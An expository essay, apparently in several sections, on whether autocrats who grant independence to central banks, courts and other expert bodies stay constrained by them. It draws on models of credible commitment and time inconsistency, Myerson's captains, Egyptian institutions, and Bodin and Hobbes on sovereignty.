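# Do autocrats who empower technocratic institutions actually stay constrained by them?

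## What it means for a ruler to be constrained by experts

In January 1939, the directors of Germany's central bank told Adolf Hitler in a memorandum that it was time to stop financing the state with newly created money (in Hjalmar Schacht's *Telegram and letter to Hitler*, 1939). Within two weeks, Hitler dismissed Schacht, the bank's president, and replaced him with the economics minister.

Rulers whom nobody can vote out or sue have often handed decisions to experts. They have set up central banks, audit offices and economic teams, and have written laws that bar the rest of the state from interfering with them. Bodea, Garriga and Higashijima (2017), in *Economic Institutions and Autocratic Breakdown*, counted 130 reforms between 1970 and 2010 in which authoritarian governments changed the legal independence of their central banks, and 102 of these increased it. It is disputed whether such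 arrangements limit the ruler or last only as long as the ruler agrees with the experts.

Most of the evidence comes from central banks, because nearly every country has one, their statutes are easy to compare, and they can withhold money that rulers badly want. A central bank issues the currency, influences interest rates, and can lend to the government. Lending by creating money gives the ruler cash immediately, but prices rise if the bank creates money faster than the economy produces goods.

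### Autocrats, experts and delegation

An autocrat is a ruler, or a small ruling group, whom no election or court can reliably remove or overrule. Many autocracies hold elections and keep their courts open, but the ruler wins in both. Bodea and colleagues sort autocracies by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. A ruling party controls them in a dominant-party regime, while one leader and a narrow circle control them in a personalist regime. The other types are military juntas and monarchies.

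A technocratic institution is a body staffed by people chosen for their expertise and given authority over a defined set of decisions. A ruler delegates by giving such a body the power to make those decisions, and may or may not be able to take that power back in practice, whatever the law says.

These definitions leave open whether experts can constrain an autocrat, though they can seem to settle it. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros observes that almost all scholars of dictatorship regard freedom from legal restraint as its hallmark, then challenges the conclusion they draw from this. If these scholars are right, a statute alone cannot constrain an autocrat. The autocrat might still leave the experts alone because overriding them would be too damaging.

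Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who owns a decision, and an agent, who makes it on the principal's behalf, as an electrician does for a homeowner. Principals delegate because the agent often knows more. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) explains that the agent is often better placed to decide, even if the principal is formally in charge. The usual worry is that the agent will shirk or disobey. When the principal is an autocrat, they may also take back the authority they delegated, and no court has the power to stop them.

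In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A dictator who cannot follow a table of foreign payments may sign whatever the economic team proposes, which gives the team a great deal of real authority. But the dictator still has formal authority and can take back control if the two sides want different things.

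### The test of constraint

Experts constrain a ruler when they decide against what the ruler wants at that moment, and the ruler could try to overrule them but holds back for fear of losing too much. A ruler who overrules or dismisses experts might lose foreign loans, for example, or the loyalty of colleagues.

To apply the test, let G be what the ruler expects to gain by getting their own way, and C what they expect to lose by overriding the experts.

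- If G is zero or less, the ruler already prefers the experts' decision and has nothing to be restrained from.
- If G is positive but smaller than C, the ruler is constrained.
- If G is larger than C, the ruler overrides the experts.

Hitler's dismissal of Schacht falls under the last line. On this definition, constraint also depends on how much a ruler would gain and lose by overriding the experts. A penalty large enough to stop a president from demanding slightly cheaper loans may be far too small when the army has not been paid. A central bank's record of blocking small demands is therefore weak evidence that it could block large ones.

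Advice is one of several things that look like constraint from the outside but fail the test. Suppose a president reads the central bank's warning against raising public wages, then raises them anyway. The experts were consulted, but the president made the decision. A president persuaded by the warning would not be constrained either, because they would no longer want to raise wages. Such influence can matter a great deal to how well a country is governed, but it gives no protection against a ruler who has stopped listening.

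Agreement is harder to tell apart from constraint, because the experts really do decide. A general who detests inflation might appoint a central bank governor who also detests it, and the two might never quarrel in ten years. The governor may have wide powers and use them daily, but G has been zero the whole time, so nobody has learned what C is.

A ruler can also use experts to deflect blame. For example, a ruler might secretly order a devaluation, then dismiss the central bank governor on television when the price of bread goes up. The governor has to look independent for this to work, because people don't blame an official for carrying out orders. Bodea and colleagues treat this as one of the main reasons an autocrat would want a nominally independent central bank, since a leader who rules alone would otherwise take full responsibility for a failing economy. They cite Venezuela in January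 2017, when President Nicolás Maduro fired the head of the central bank over unrest that had followed after Maduro's own order was carried out.

A ruler may also delegate to constrain successors. For example, an ageing dictator who plans to hand over power in a year might give the central bank's governor a ten-year term. This may constrain the next ruler, which may be the law's whole purpose, but the dictator who signed it gives up at most one year of control.

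A ruler's motive for delegating power does not determine whether the delegation constrains the ruler. Bodea and colleagues argue that a bank set up to display competence or absorb blame can later restrict the ruler who created it, if others in the regime have a say. Knowing the motive is useful mainly as a reminder that an institution's existence proves very little about whether it constrains the ruler.

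### Why quiet periods prove little

Suppose a central bank has gone fifteen years without a public quarrel with the president. The president may have wanted to interfere but been deterred by the likely consequences, or may never have wanted to interfere at all. In both cases interest rates follow the governor's judgement and the governor serves out the term, so an observer who sees only these facts cannot tell whether the president was constrained. A third possibility is that the governor has worked out what the president wants and does it without being asked.

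A central bank's independence in practice, as opposed to in law, is hard to measure. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, used frequent turnover of governors as a sign of dependence, reasoning that a government that often changes its governor can keep choosing people who will do what it wants. They put the threshold for concern at around one change every four or five years. But they warned that long tenure does not necessarily show independence, because a subservient governor may also stay in office for a long time. In other cases, a governor who has outlasted several governments may have built up enough reputation to resist real pressure.

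The competing explanations predict different outcomes when a ruler and the experts openly disagree. G is then clearly positive, and what happens next gives some idea of C. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports to build a data set of such disagreements, covering 118 central banks for every quarter from 2010 to 2018. Where a report mentioned political pressure, Binder recorded whether the bank was resisting it or succumbing to it. About 10% of the banks came under reported pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser monetary policy. The method only partly solves the problem, because a bank that obeys before anyone has to ask would be recorded as under no pressure.

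A collection of famous clashes between rulers and experts will make the experts look weaker than they are. A ruler who knows that overriding experts would have serious consequences may never start the fight, so the quarrels that do break out tend to come from places where the consequences were minor or the ruler misjudged them. Private records help correct for this bias. Barros worked from the verbatim minutes of the secret sessions of Chile's military junta, which can reveal disagreements that never reached the public.

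Stories of famous clashes also get exaggerated as they are retold. According to BusinessLive's *Don't touch me on my licence to print money* (2017), the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin ordered the central bank to print more money, and the governor, Joseph Mubiru, refused and was executed. But according to the Bank of Uganda's own *Joseph Mubiru Profile*, he left in August 1971 when his contract expired, joined a private company, and was abducted and murdered "under unclear circumstances" after the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had appointed him as an adviser in 1972. Mubiru was certainly murdered, but it is much less certain that he was murdered for refusing, and a case like this is weak evidence until someone finds a dated document.

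### Independence in law and in practice

Legal independence is the protection from interference that written law gives a body, while practical independence is how free from interference it actually is. Most statistical work starts from the law, because laws are much easier to collect than evidence of private contacts, such as phone calls between a ruler's office and a central bank.

The standard measure is the index that Cukierman and colleagues published in 1992. It scores a central bank's statute on 16 items in four groups, rating each item from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), and combines the scores into a single figure on the same scale.

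| What the law covers | Weight | Examples of a score of 0 | Examples of a score of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The governor: term, appointment, dismissal, other offices | 0.20 | The executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally | The law has no provision for dismissal |
| Policy: who sets it, who has the last word, role in the budget | 0.15 | The executive has unconditional priority in a conflict | The bank has the last word on its legal objectives |
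| The bank's objectives | 0.15 | Price stability is not among them | Price stability is the main or only one, and overrides other government goals |
| Lending to government: eight items on amounts, terms and borrowers | 0.50 | The law sets no limits | The law forbids it |

Suppose a central bank's governor serves for six years (0.75), is appointed by the president alone (0), can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and may hold no other office (1.00). The average is 0.645, which at a weight of 0.20 adds 0.129 to the bank's score. The bank sets policy by itself (1.00), the executive has the final say subject to due process (0.20), and the bank has no part in the budget (0). The executive's final say counts for half of this group and the other two items for a quarter each, which gives 0.35 and adds about 0.05. An objective of price stability alongside a sound banking system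 (0.60) adds 0.09. The total is then 0.27, which the lending clauses can raise to as much as 0.77.

The index gives little weight to dismissal, although sacking the governor is the most direct way to overrule a central bank. Dismissal is one of four equal items in a group worth 0.20, so a ruler who takes the right to dismiss the governor at will lowers the score by at most 0.05. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) extends the index to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and puts the world average at between 0.58 and 0.6 since 2010. Reforms since 2000 have mostly strengthened the other three groups. The legal protection of governors has not increased on average, and in Latin America it has declined.

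The index also deliberately omits how officials apply the law. Argentine law gave central bank governors four-year terms, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about one year on average. Cukierman and colleagues found hardly any correlation between legal scores and governor turnover. The law can also lag behind events. A 1937 statute formally ended the independence of Schacht's bank, but the newsletter Notes on the Crises (2024) dates the real loss to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

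Newer data also show a gap between legal and practical independence. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024) finds that a central bank's legal independence score is almost unrelated to how often politicians pressure it. Turkey's central bank scored 0.9, higher than roughly nine banks in ten, but came under pressure in 60% of the quarters studied. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) measures practical independence by using news coverage to identify which of 132 changes of governor in 28 countries were politically motivated. Where such changes were the majority, long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above the official target, and where they were the norm, more than two points above it. Legal scores showed no such pattern. Most of these 28 countries hold competitive elections,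 so the finding is better evidence about how well legal scores measure independence than about dictators.

Bodea and colleagues found that the average legal score between 1970 and 2010 was nearly the same in autocracies (0.45) as in democracies (0.48). Among autocracies, personalist regimes had the highest average. Their leaders have the fewest colleagues to answer to and are unlikely to be the rulers whom experts constrain most, so a high score in an autocracy is best read as a record of what the ruler was willing to sign.

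### Three positions

One view is that delegation binds autocrats because they would lose more than they would gain by going back on it. Another is that experts keep their powers only while the ruler agrees with them, because the ruler can take those powers back. A third, intermediate view is that experts bind a ruler only where someone else, such as a ruling party or a fellow commander, can punish the ruler for overriding them.

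## First position: delegation binds because breaking it is costly

An autocrat who can break any promise has trouble getting people to rely on one. People lend money, build factories and agree wages according to what they think the ruler will do later. If they expect the ruler to cheat, they protect themselves in ways that hurt the ruler. On this view, a selfish autocrat has good reason to hand some decisions to experts and to ensure that taking them back would damage the autocrat's own interests. The ruler gives up some freedom and gets cheaper loans, lower inflation or more loyal followers.

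The ruler needs a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the ruler will still have reason to keep it later. A sincere promise is not enough, because the ruler's interests can change once others have acted on it.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem arises even for a government that wants only what is best for its people and understands the economy well. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once the houses are standing, its best choice is to protect them. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

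Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it. But inventors who expect this will invent less. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today is one the government will want to abandon after people have relied on it.

Inflation is the case that matters most for central banks. Suppose workers and firms agree next year's wages expecting prices to rise by 2%. If prices rise by 5% instead, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people and output rises for a while. A government in debt also gains, because it repays its lenders in money that buys less. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of the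 US public debt by about $10 billion, slightly more than the government earned from creating money that year.

Inflation raises output only if people do not expect it. Workers who expect the government to inflate ask for higher wages in advance, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra output.

Rogoff's remedy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. People then expect low inflation because they know the banker has little wish to surprise them with higher inflation. Such a banker, however, does too little to steady employment when the economy suffers a large shock, so Rogoff's ideal banker gives inflation a large weight but still cares about jobs.

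### A worked example

Suppose that each point of inflation above what people expected raises output by one point above its normal level. A ruler dislikes inflation but would like output to be 4 points above normal. The ruler's loss, which they want to keep as small as possible, is:

loss = ½ × inflation² + ½ × b × (output − 4)²

Here b measures how much the ruler cares about output compared with inflation. Let b be 0.5.

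If the ruler sets policy, they take people's expectations as given and raise inflation until a little more would do as much harm as good, which happens when inflation equals b × (4 − output). People anticipate this, so output stays at its normal level of zero. Inflation is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the loss is 2 + 4 = 6. With zero inflation the loss would be 4, but nobody would believe this ruler's promise to keep inflation at zero.

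Now suppose the ruler appoints a banker whose b is 0.1. By the same reasoning, inflation is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the ruler's loss, still calculated with a b of 0.5, falls to 0.08 + 4 = 4.08.

Once people have signed wage contracts that assume inflation of 0.4, the ruler could sack the banker and set inflation at the ruler's own preferred rate, about 1.47. Output would rise to 1.07 above normal, and the ruler's loss would fall to about 3.23.

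| Who decides | Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Ruler's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.00 |
| The banker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.08 |
| The ruler, after a surprise override | 0.4 | 1.47 | 1.07 | 3.23 |

The ruler's gain from an override, G, is 4.08 − 3.23, or about 0.85. If the override cost, C, is higher than this, the banker stays and the ruler is 1.92 better off than without a banker. If C is lower, people foresee the sacking and expect high inflation again, so the appointment achieves nothing. The ruler therefore wants C to be high when appointing the banker but would like it to be low afterward.

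Stricter experts need stronger protection against being overridden. A banker who cared only about inflation would bring it down to zero and reduce the ruler's loss by just another 0.08, to 4. But the ruler's gain from a surprise override would rise from 0.85 to 1.33.

Emergencies raise the gain from overriding much more. Suppose a war breaks out after people have signed their contracts, and the ruler now wants output to be 8 points above normal. If the banker keeps inflation at 0.4, the gain jumps to 4.32, about five times what it was. An override cost of 1 would have protected the banker in an ordinary year but is now too small. A banker who wanted to keep the job could raise inflation to about 1.65, just enough to make dismissal not worthwhile.

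The example also explains why a ruler might sincerely appoint a strict central banker and then pressure them. Rogoff pointed out in a 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, that a legislature may complain that its central banker keeps interest rates too high and reappoint them anyway. The legislature wants looser money now but also wants people to expect low inflation next year.

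In Dziuda and Pflueger's *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (2026), politicians choose strict central bankers because this improves their chances of re-election. Their example is Ronald Reagan, who publicly supported Paul Volcker, the strict chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and reappointed him in 1983. Reagan's team had, at least once, pressed Volcker not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections. An autocrat doesn't have this electoral reason to choose a strict banker, so the reward for doing so has to come from somewhere else, such as cheaper borrowing.

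### Where the override cost comes from

The worked example assumes that a government loses something by overriding the banker. Critics of delegation object that this assumes away the problem. According to *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the temptation, because a government that would have broken its promise about inflation can break its promise to leave the bank alone. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, likewise argued that delegation does not solve the problem if the government can appoint and replace bankers at will and without losing anything.

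Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, replied that the cost of replacing a banker, combined with the right incentives for the banker, makes zero inflation possible in some economies whose governments care too little about the future to sustain it otherwise. Bilbiie (2006) found that these costs solve the problem fully only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the bank's contract, but a full solution requires the best possible policy, which is a demanding standard. In the worked example, an override cost just above 0.85 secures 1.92 of the 2 points that a perfect commitment to zero inflation would be worth. The critics are right that delegation is worthless if overriding is free, but a moderate cost can achieve a lot in ordinary times.

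A ruler has less reason to break a delegation if doing so takes time. Surprise inflation helps a ruler only until people adjust their wages and prices, so even a charter that the government can revoke is useful if revoking it takes long enough, as Rogoff observed. In the United States, committee hearings and debates slow any major change in the law. But Rogoff took seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil" and that the government would overrule it at once in any serious conflict. The delays depend on somebody in the legislature wanting to use them. An autocrat who rules by decree can change the law overnight, unless other powerful people in the regime can object, as the third position requires.

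Breaking a promise can also damage a ruler's reputation. Barro and Gordon considered a public that responds to a broken promise by expecting high inflation in the following period, and then trusts the government again. In the worked example, the ruler loses 6 − 4.08 = 1.92 from one period of lost trust. This outweighs the immediate gain of 0.85 as long as the ruler values the next period at least 0.44 times as much as the present one. A king who expects to rule for decades probably values the future that much, but a general who fears a coup next month might not.

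A ruler with a good reputation could keep inflation low without a central bank, but Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that the bank makes a broken promise easy to notice. A politician who has only promised low inflation can say that people misunderstood. Sacking a governor who refused an order is much harder to explain away, because it makes the front page. Lohmann calls the politician's resulting loss an audience cost, and argues that an institution binds only if it has an audience that can and will punish whoever breaks it.

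Different institutions have different audiences. When France tied the franc to the German mark, a devaluation risked angering French voters, frightening investors and damaging cooperation with other European governments. Few voters know or care whether their central bank has missed a target for money supply growth, so only specialists would react. Specialists can also forgive a breach they think circumstances justified, while a mass of voters can only coordinate on something simple.

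Most of Lohmann's examples come from democracies, where voters can remove the government. An autocrat has to fear other audiences, mainly people who can take their money elsewhere and people the regime depends on. The first position rests on how much these two groups can hurt a ruler.

### Lenders and investors

The English Crown after 1688 is the classic example of a ruler who could borrow more because its power was limited. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Stuart kings had been poor credit risks because nobody could make them pay. They had forced wealthy subjects to lend, delayed repayment and dismissed judges who got in their way. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges later gained protection from dismissal. Lenders responded quickly, and the government's debt rose from about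 £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which helped pay for a long war against France.

This shows how valuable a constraint can be to the person under it, but it is weaker evidence that autocrats will choose one. Parliament had helped to drive out one king and could threaten to do the same to the next. That threat, rather than the wording of a law, deterred the king from overriding the constraint. William III accepted these terms along with the throne. An autocrat who already holds power and signs a statute protecting the central bank does not create a body with Parliament's power to threaten a ruler's removal.

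Foreign investors can play a similar role from outside parliament. In *Gatekeepers of Growth* (1997), Sylvia Maxfield argued that governments in developing countries give their central banks more independence to show potential investors that they are creditworthy. Her case studies were mostly of authoritarian countries. According to Bodea and colleagues' summary, she found that central banks were more likely to gain autonomy where a country had few restrictions on moving money across its borders, or had trouble paying for its imports and foreign debts. Investors have the most power over a government in these conditions, because it has more to lose by upsetting them when they can leave easily or when it urgently needs their money.

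Maxfield also found that the central banks of Brazil, Thailand, Mexico and South Korea gained autonomy when their governments were secure in office. This fits the argument about reputation, since a government that expects to last has more to gain from being trusted in the future. Another possible explanation is that a secure government has less need to take money from the central bank, so it gives up little by leaving the bank alone.

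Investors may not bind autocrats very tightly, for two reasons. Investors' power depends on the ruler's need for their money, so it should shrink when, for example, the price of a country's oil exports doubles. It also depends on investors checking how the law is applied, not only what it says. Bodea and colleagues cite research suggesting that many governments reformed their central banks because doing so had become the international norm, or because they were competing for investment and for loans from international lenders. If a new statute is enough to attract the money, a ruler can get it without giving up control.

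### Supporters who can desert together

The people who keep a ruler in power can punish the ruler much more severely than investors can. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models why a selfish leader might want these supporters to have this power.

In the model, a leader takes power by winning a battle with the help of captains, and promises them a share of the country's revenue in return. After the victory, the leader would rather keep the money. But challengers turn up at random, and the leader needs captains to fight each of them. Captains won't fight for a leader who is likely to cheat them.

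A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ), where s measures how much a larger force helps. Myerson's example sets s at 1.5, revenue at 90 a year, the cost to each captain at 5 per battle, the discount rate at 0.05 and the challenge rate at 0.2, which means one challenger every five years on average. If the leader and every rival have equally large forces, the leader has an even chance of winning each battle.

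A captain then must receive at least 5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5 a year for fighting to be worthwhile. A ruler who pays n captains keeps 90 − 2.5n a year. Allowing for the discount rate and the risk of losing a battle, this income is worth (90 − 2.5n) / 0.15. A ruler who pays nobody keeps 90 a year but falls to the next challenger, so cheating is worth 90 / 0.25 = 360.

How many captains the ruler can credibly promise to pay depends on what happens when the ruler cheats one of them:

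- **The captains never meet.** A cheated captain leaves, but the others do not find out and keep fighting. Dropping one captain saves 2.5 a year and makes the next defeat slightly more likely. With more than 12 captains the saving is worth the risk, so the ruler can credibly keep only 12.
- **The captains meet in what Myerson calls a weak court.** If the ruler cheats one, they all refuse to fight the next challenger. The ruler keeps paying as long as (90 − 2.5n) / 0.15 is at least 360, which allows about 14 captains.
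- **The captains meet in a strong court.** They can remove a cheating ruler immediately, so cheating is worth nothing. The ruler keeps paying as long as there is any revenue left, which allows up to 36.

The difference between 12 and 14 is small, and most of the benefit comes from the captains' ability to depose the ruler. Competition between leaders makes that ability decisive. Myerson shows that, with these numbers, leaders who can choose how many captains to recruit will settle on 30 each. A ruler gets 100 from paying 30 captains, far less than the 360 from cheating them and waiting for the next challenger. Captains can see this, so a leader with a weak court, or none, cannot recruit anyone against rivals with 30 captains. Leaders who want to win therefore have to create a group that can depose them.

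This is the strongest argument that an autocrat would accept limits out of self-interest, but it is about fighters. A central bank governor who resigns in protest takes no soldiers with them. Applying the model to experts needs an extra step, which Myerson partly supplies. A ruler may be afraid to break a formal constitution if supporters would see this as like cheating one of them, especially if the ruler has always claimed to obey it. Army officers with savings in the national currency might see the sacking of a governor this way. But a ruler can cheat people whom the supporters regard as outsiders without losing their trust. Foreign-trained economists with no friends in the army could easily be seen as outsiders.

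The model also does not easily explain rulers such as Stalin, who terrorised their own followers and stayed in power. Myerson argues that a tyrant can spread enough suspicion to stop supporters from acting together, and that the early supporters must have misjudged the person they were helping. If he is right, a leader can use the court to win power and then escape its control. A weak court also becomes less able to constrain the ruler as challengers become very rare, because the ruler seldom needs anyone to fight. The whole argument assumes that rulers need human supporters, which might stop being true if machines could do the fighting.

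### Egypt's constitutional court and central bank

Egypt shows how much an autocrat's need for investors can protect experts. Gamal Abdel Nasser's government nationalised much of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s, and investors had good reason to fear that it could happen again. Tamir Moustafa argued in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007) that Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, created the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979 partly to reassure them. The court could strike down unconstitutional laws, including laws that took people's property.

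In the 1980s and 1990s the judges also ruled repeatedly against the government on matters other than property. Their decisions on the election laws led to the dissolution of parliament in 1987 and 1990, and in 2000 they ruled that judges had to supervise the voting in parliamentary elections. President Hosni Mubarak obeyed these rulings even though the government had defended the laws in question, which looks like real constraint.

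The court constrained Mubarak only within limits. Moustafa points out that it avoided challenging the emergency and military courts that the regime used against its most serious opponents. After each dissolution, Mubarak's party won a large majority in the new parliament, so obeying had hurt him relatively little. Having judges at the polling stations threatened him more directly. Around 2001 Mubarak used a power he had held all along to appoint a new chief justice from outside the court. He also added other new judges, and the court gave the government much less trouble after that.

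The history of Egypt's central bank is similar. Egypt rewrote its central bank law in 1975 and again in 2003. Bodea and colleagues use this history to argue that such laws matter even in autocracies, because a ruler has no reason to rewrite a law that has no effect. The 1975 reform fits their argument poorly. It brought the bank closer to the government by letting the governor hold other public offices, but it also made the limits on lending to the government more explicit.

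The 2003 reform fits much better. It followed an open dispute between the governor and the finance minister, in which the bank gained most of the ministry's responsibilities. The new law made stable prices secondary to the government's general economic policy and required the bank to agree its goals with the government. It also shortened the governor's term, had the governor report directly to the president, and made the limits on lending vaguer. The government then rewarded its supporters with public works, higher pensions, bonuses for state employees and payments for votes.

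Officials presented both reforms as ways of strengthening the central bank. They presumably thought that openly weakening it would harm them, as the first position predicts. But this deterrent was weak enough that they could get around it with a new statute and a misleading explanation. Mubarak did not need to defy the experts publicly in either institution. He could change the judges and the law instead, which investors would find much harder to recognise as a broken promise.

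## Second position: what a ruler grants, a ruler can take back

Mubarak could bring Egypt's judges and central bankers back under control without breaking any law, because he had kept the power to choose judges and have statutes rewritten. On the second view, delegation by an autocrat normally works like this. The argument has three premises:

1. The ruler makes the rules, including those that protect the experts.
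2. Whoever makes a rule can change it or break it.
3. No one can punish the ruler for doing so.

If all three premises are true, the rules do not bind the ruler. Under the third premise, the ruler loses nothing by overriding the experts (C = 0 in the earlier test), and so overrides them whenever they stand in the way.

### Bodin and Hobbes

The French jurist Jean Bodin published *The Six Books of the Republic* in 1576, during the wars between Catholics and Huguenots. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he was convinced that only a prince with absolute and indivisible power could restore peace. Such a prince was not bound by earlier princes' laws or his own. Bodin compared officials to borrowers. The lender still owns the goods, and a ruler who lends authority can take it back.

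Bodin made an exception for contracts, which he thought bound a prince whether the other party was a subject or a foreigner. A ruler who promised foreign lenders in a loan agreement to leave the central bank alone would therefore have a duty to keep that promise, while a ruler who only passed a law to that effect could repeal it. But this duty came from the law of God and nature, and no court could enforce it.

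Thomas Hobbes reached the same conclusion in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a sovereign who can repeal a troublesome law at any time is already free of it, because "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". He also defended the third premise. If a judge could punish the sovereign for breaking the law, the judge would be the real sovereign, and someone else would then need the power to punish the judge, and so on without end. Hobbes concluded that whoever is at the top must be beyond punishment.

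The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they also hold in democracies. The British Parliament could repeal the law that lets the Bank of England set interest rates. If the power to repeal a law made the law worthless, no delegation would bind any government. The other two positions therefore dispute the third premise.

Hobbes's regress shows that nobody can stand above the sovereign, but people below can still act together. The captains in Myerson's model can depose a ruler even though none of them has authority over him. A foreign bank that stops lending makes the ruler poorer without punishing him in Hobbes's sense. So the second position can't reach its conclusion about real autocrats from the nature of sovereignty alone. It also needs evidence that the losses from overriding experts are usually too small to stop a ruler who badly wants to do it.

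### Control without a confrontation

One reason to expect small losses is that a ruler can often get experts to cooperate without overruling them, most simply by choosing experts who are inclined to cooperate.

*Opportunistic, not Optimal Delegation* (Baerg, Gray and Willisch, 2020) models a leader who has to appoint a central bank governor and worries that the governor might become a political rival. The leader can see a candidate's career but not their ambitions, and gives more freedom over policy to candidates who mainly care about it than to those who seem to want political office. In 29 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2012, 40% of governors had previously been politicians. Central banks run by these former politicians had less control over policy and could lend to the government more easily than banks run by other governors. Many of these countries were democracies, but the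 gap was widest where the appointing politician faced the least electoral competition, the closest case to autocracy in this evidence.

A change of governor can also make a rise in legal independence harmless to the government. In Ukraine in 2010, the central bank's legal independence rose as its governor, Volodymyr Stelmakh, resigned under pressure to make way for Serhiy Arbuzov, who had once run for a regional council and later became deputy prime minister. A law that protects a governor from interference barely constrains a government that the governor already supports, and it hinders the next government.

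Short terms have a similar effect to careful selection. A governor who needs reappointment in two years has reason to please the ruler now, and the ruler can remove a governor by letting the term run out, without announcing a dismissal. The power to dismiss can also keep governors compliant without being used. Redwood (2022), in *Personalism and the politics of central bank independence under authoritarianism*, argues that some autocrats prefer laws that make dismissal easy because governors then know they must comply, so the ruler avoids an embarrassing public sacking.

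Budgets give rulers more control over audit offices and courts than over central banks, which usually earn their own income. A ruler can halve an audit office's staff and present the cut as a way to save money. The office keeps all its legal powers but can inspect far fewer ministries.

A ruler can also leave the experts in place and limit what they decide. In 2016 Iran's central bank governor proposed a bill that would have greatly increased the bank's independence, but it failed. In 2019 parliament passed a law that made the bank responsible for keeping prices stable but left out all the provisions on independence. Redwood reports that the president still had to approve the bank's decisions on monetary policy, so the bank could not pursue stable prices on its own authority.

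### Why insecure rulers prefer loyalty to competence

A ruler who chooses experts for their loyalty may have to accept less able ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a good vizier (a ruler's chief minister) is well informed, and is therefore also better at judging when he would benefit from betraying the ruler.

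Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a challenger asks the ruler's adviser to join a plot. Strong challengers win if the adviser helps them, weak ones lose regardless, and without the adviser's help every plot fails. Staying loyal is worth 10 to the adviser, and joining a successful plot is worth 30. Joining a failed one means execution, which counts as −40. If p is the adviser's estimate of the chance that the challenger is strong, betrayal pays when:

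30p − 40(1 − p) > 10

This means p must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

Suppose an adviser judges challengers correctly 80% of the time. If the ruler is secure, only one challenger in five is strong. The adviser mistakes some of the weak ones for strong ones, so a challenger who looks strong is strong only half the time, and the adviser stays loyal. If the ruler is insecure and half of all challengers are strong, a challenger who looks strong is strong 80% of the time, and the adviser will join the plot.

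The secure ruler can safely hire an adviser who is right up to about 91% of the time, but the insecure ruler's limit is 71%. An adviser who cannot tell strong challengers from weak ones would be loyal to either ruler, because betrayal would carry too high a risk of execution.

The insecure ruler could try to buy the able adviser's loyalty by making the job worth more, but has trouble making either rewards or punishments believable. Egorov and Sonin point out that a reward depends on the ruler's willingness to pay it later, and a punishment depends on the ruler surviving to carry it out.

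One of the two called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), suited to illustrating events rather than forecasting them precisely. Central bankers also differ from viziers because few of them could lead a coup, but they know more than almost anyone else about how the regime pays its soldiers and supporters. After Myanmar's military coup in February 2021, more than a thousand protesters gathered outside the central bank and asked its staff to join them, and Redwood reports that many did. A banker among the protesters said a strike there would make it hard for the junta to manage money.

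In the model, experts can also be both able and safe. An economist whom no challenger would reward, perhaps because they are a foreigner or have no allies, gains nothing from betraying the ruler, however well informed they are. Hiring such a person solves the ruler's problem, but someone without allies is also badly placed to resist the ruler. Either way, an insecure ruler's experts are unlikely to defy the ruler successfully.

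In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, this gets worse over time. Repression reduces the threats to a ruler but makes losing power more dangerous, presumably because a ruler who has jailed or killed opponents can expect worse treatment afterward. The ruler then values loyalty even more, and better-informed subordinates have no chance of stopping a disastrous decision.

### Why sign the law at all?

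Autocrats pass many of these laws, which is strange if the laws do not bind. Most of the 130 reforms that Bodea and colleagues counted increased legal independence, and autocracies scored almost as high as democracies on average. Dominant-party and personalist regimes changed their laws most often, roughly once every two decades per country.

Few of these rulers seem to have been trying to constrain a successor as they left power. Bodea and colleagues found that the reforms were spread fairly evenly over the regimes' time in power, and only nine of the 130 came in the two years before a regime fell.

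Proponents of the second position answer that a statute can be useful to a ruler who expects to ignore it, for example by impressing investors. The University of Chicago thesis *Why Do Personalist Autocrats Implement Central Bank Independence?* (2023) finds support for the idea that personalist autocrats use independence to show that they are open to investment and feel secure in office. In Peru in the early 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori made central bank reform part of an effort to win legitimacy through economic development.

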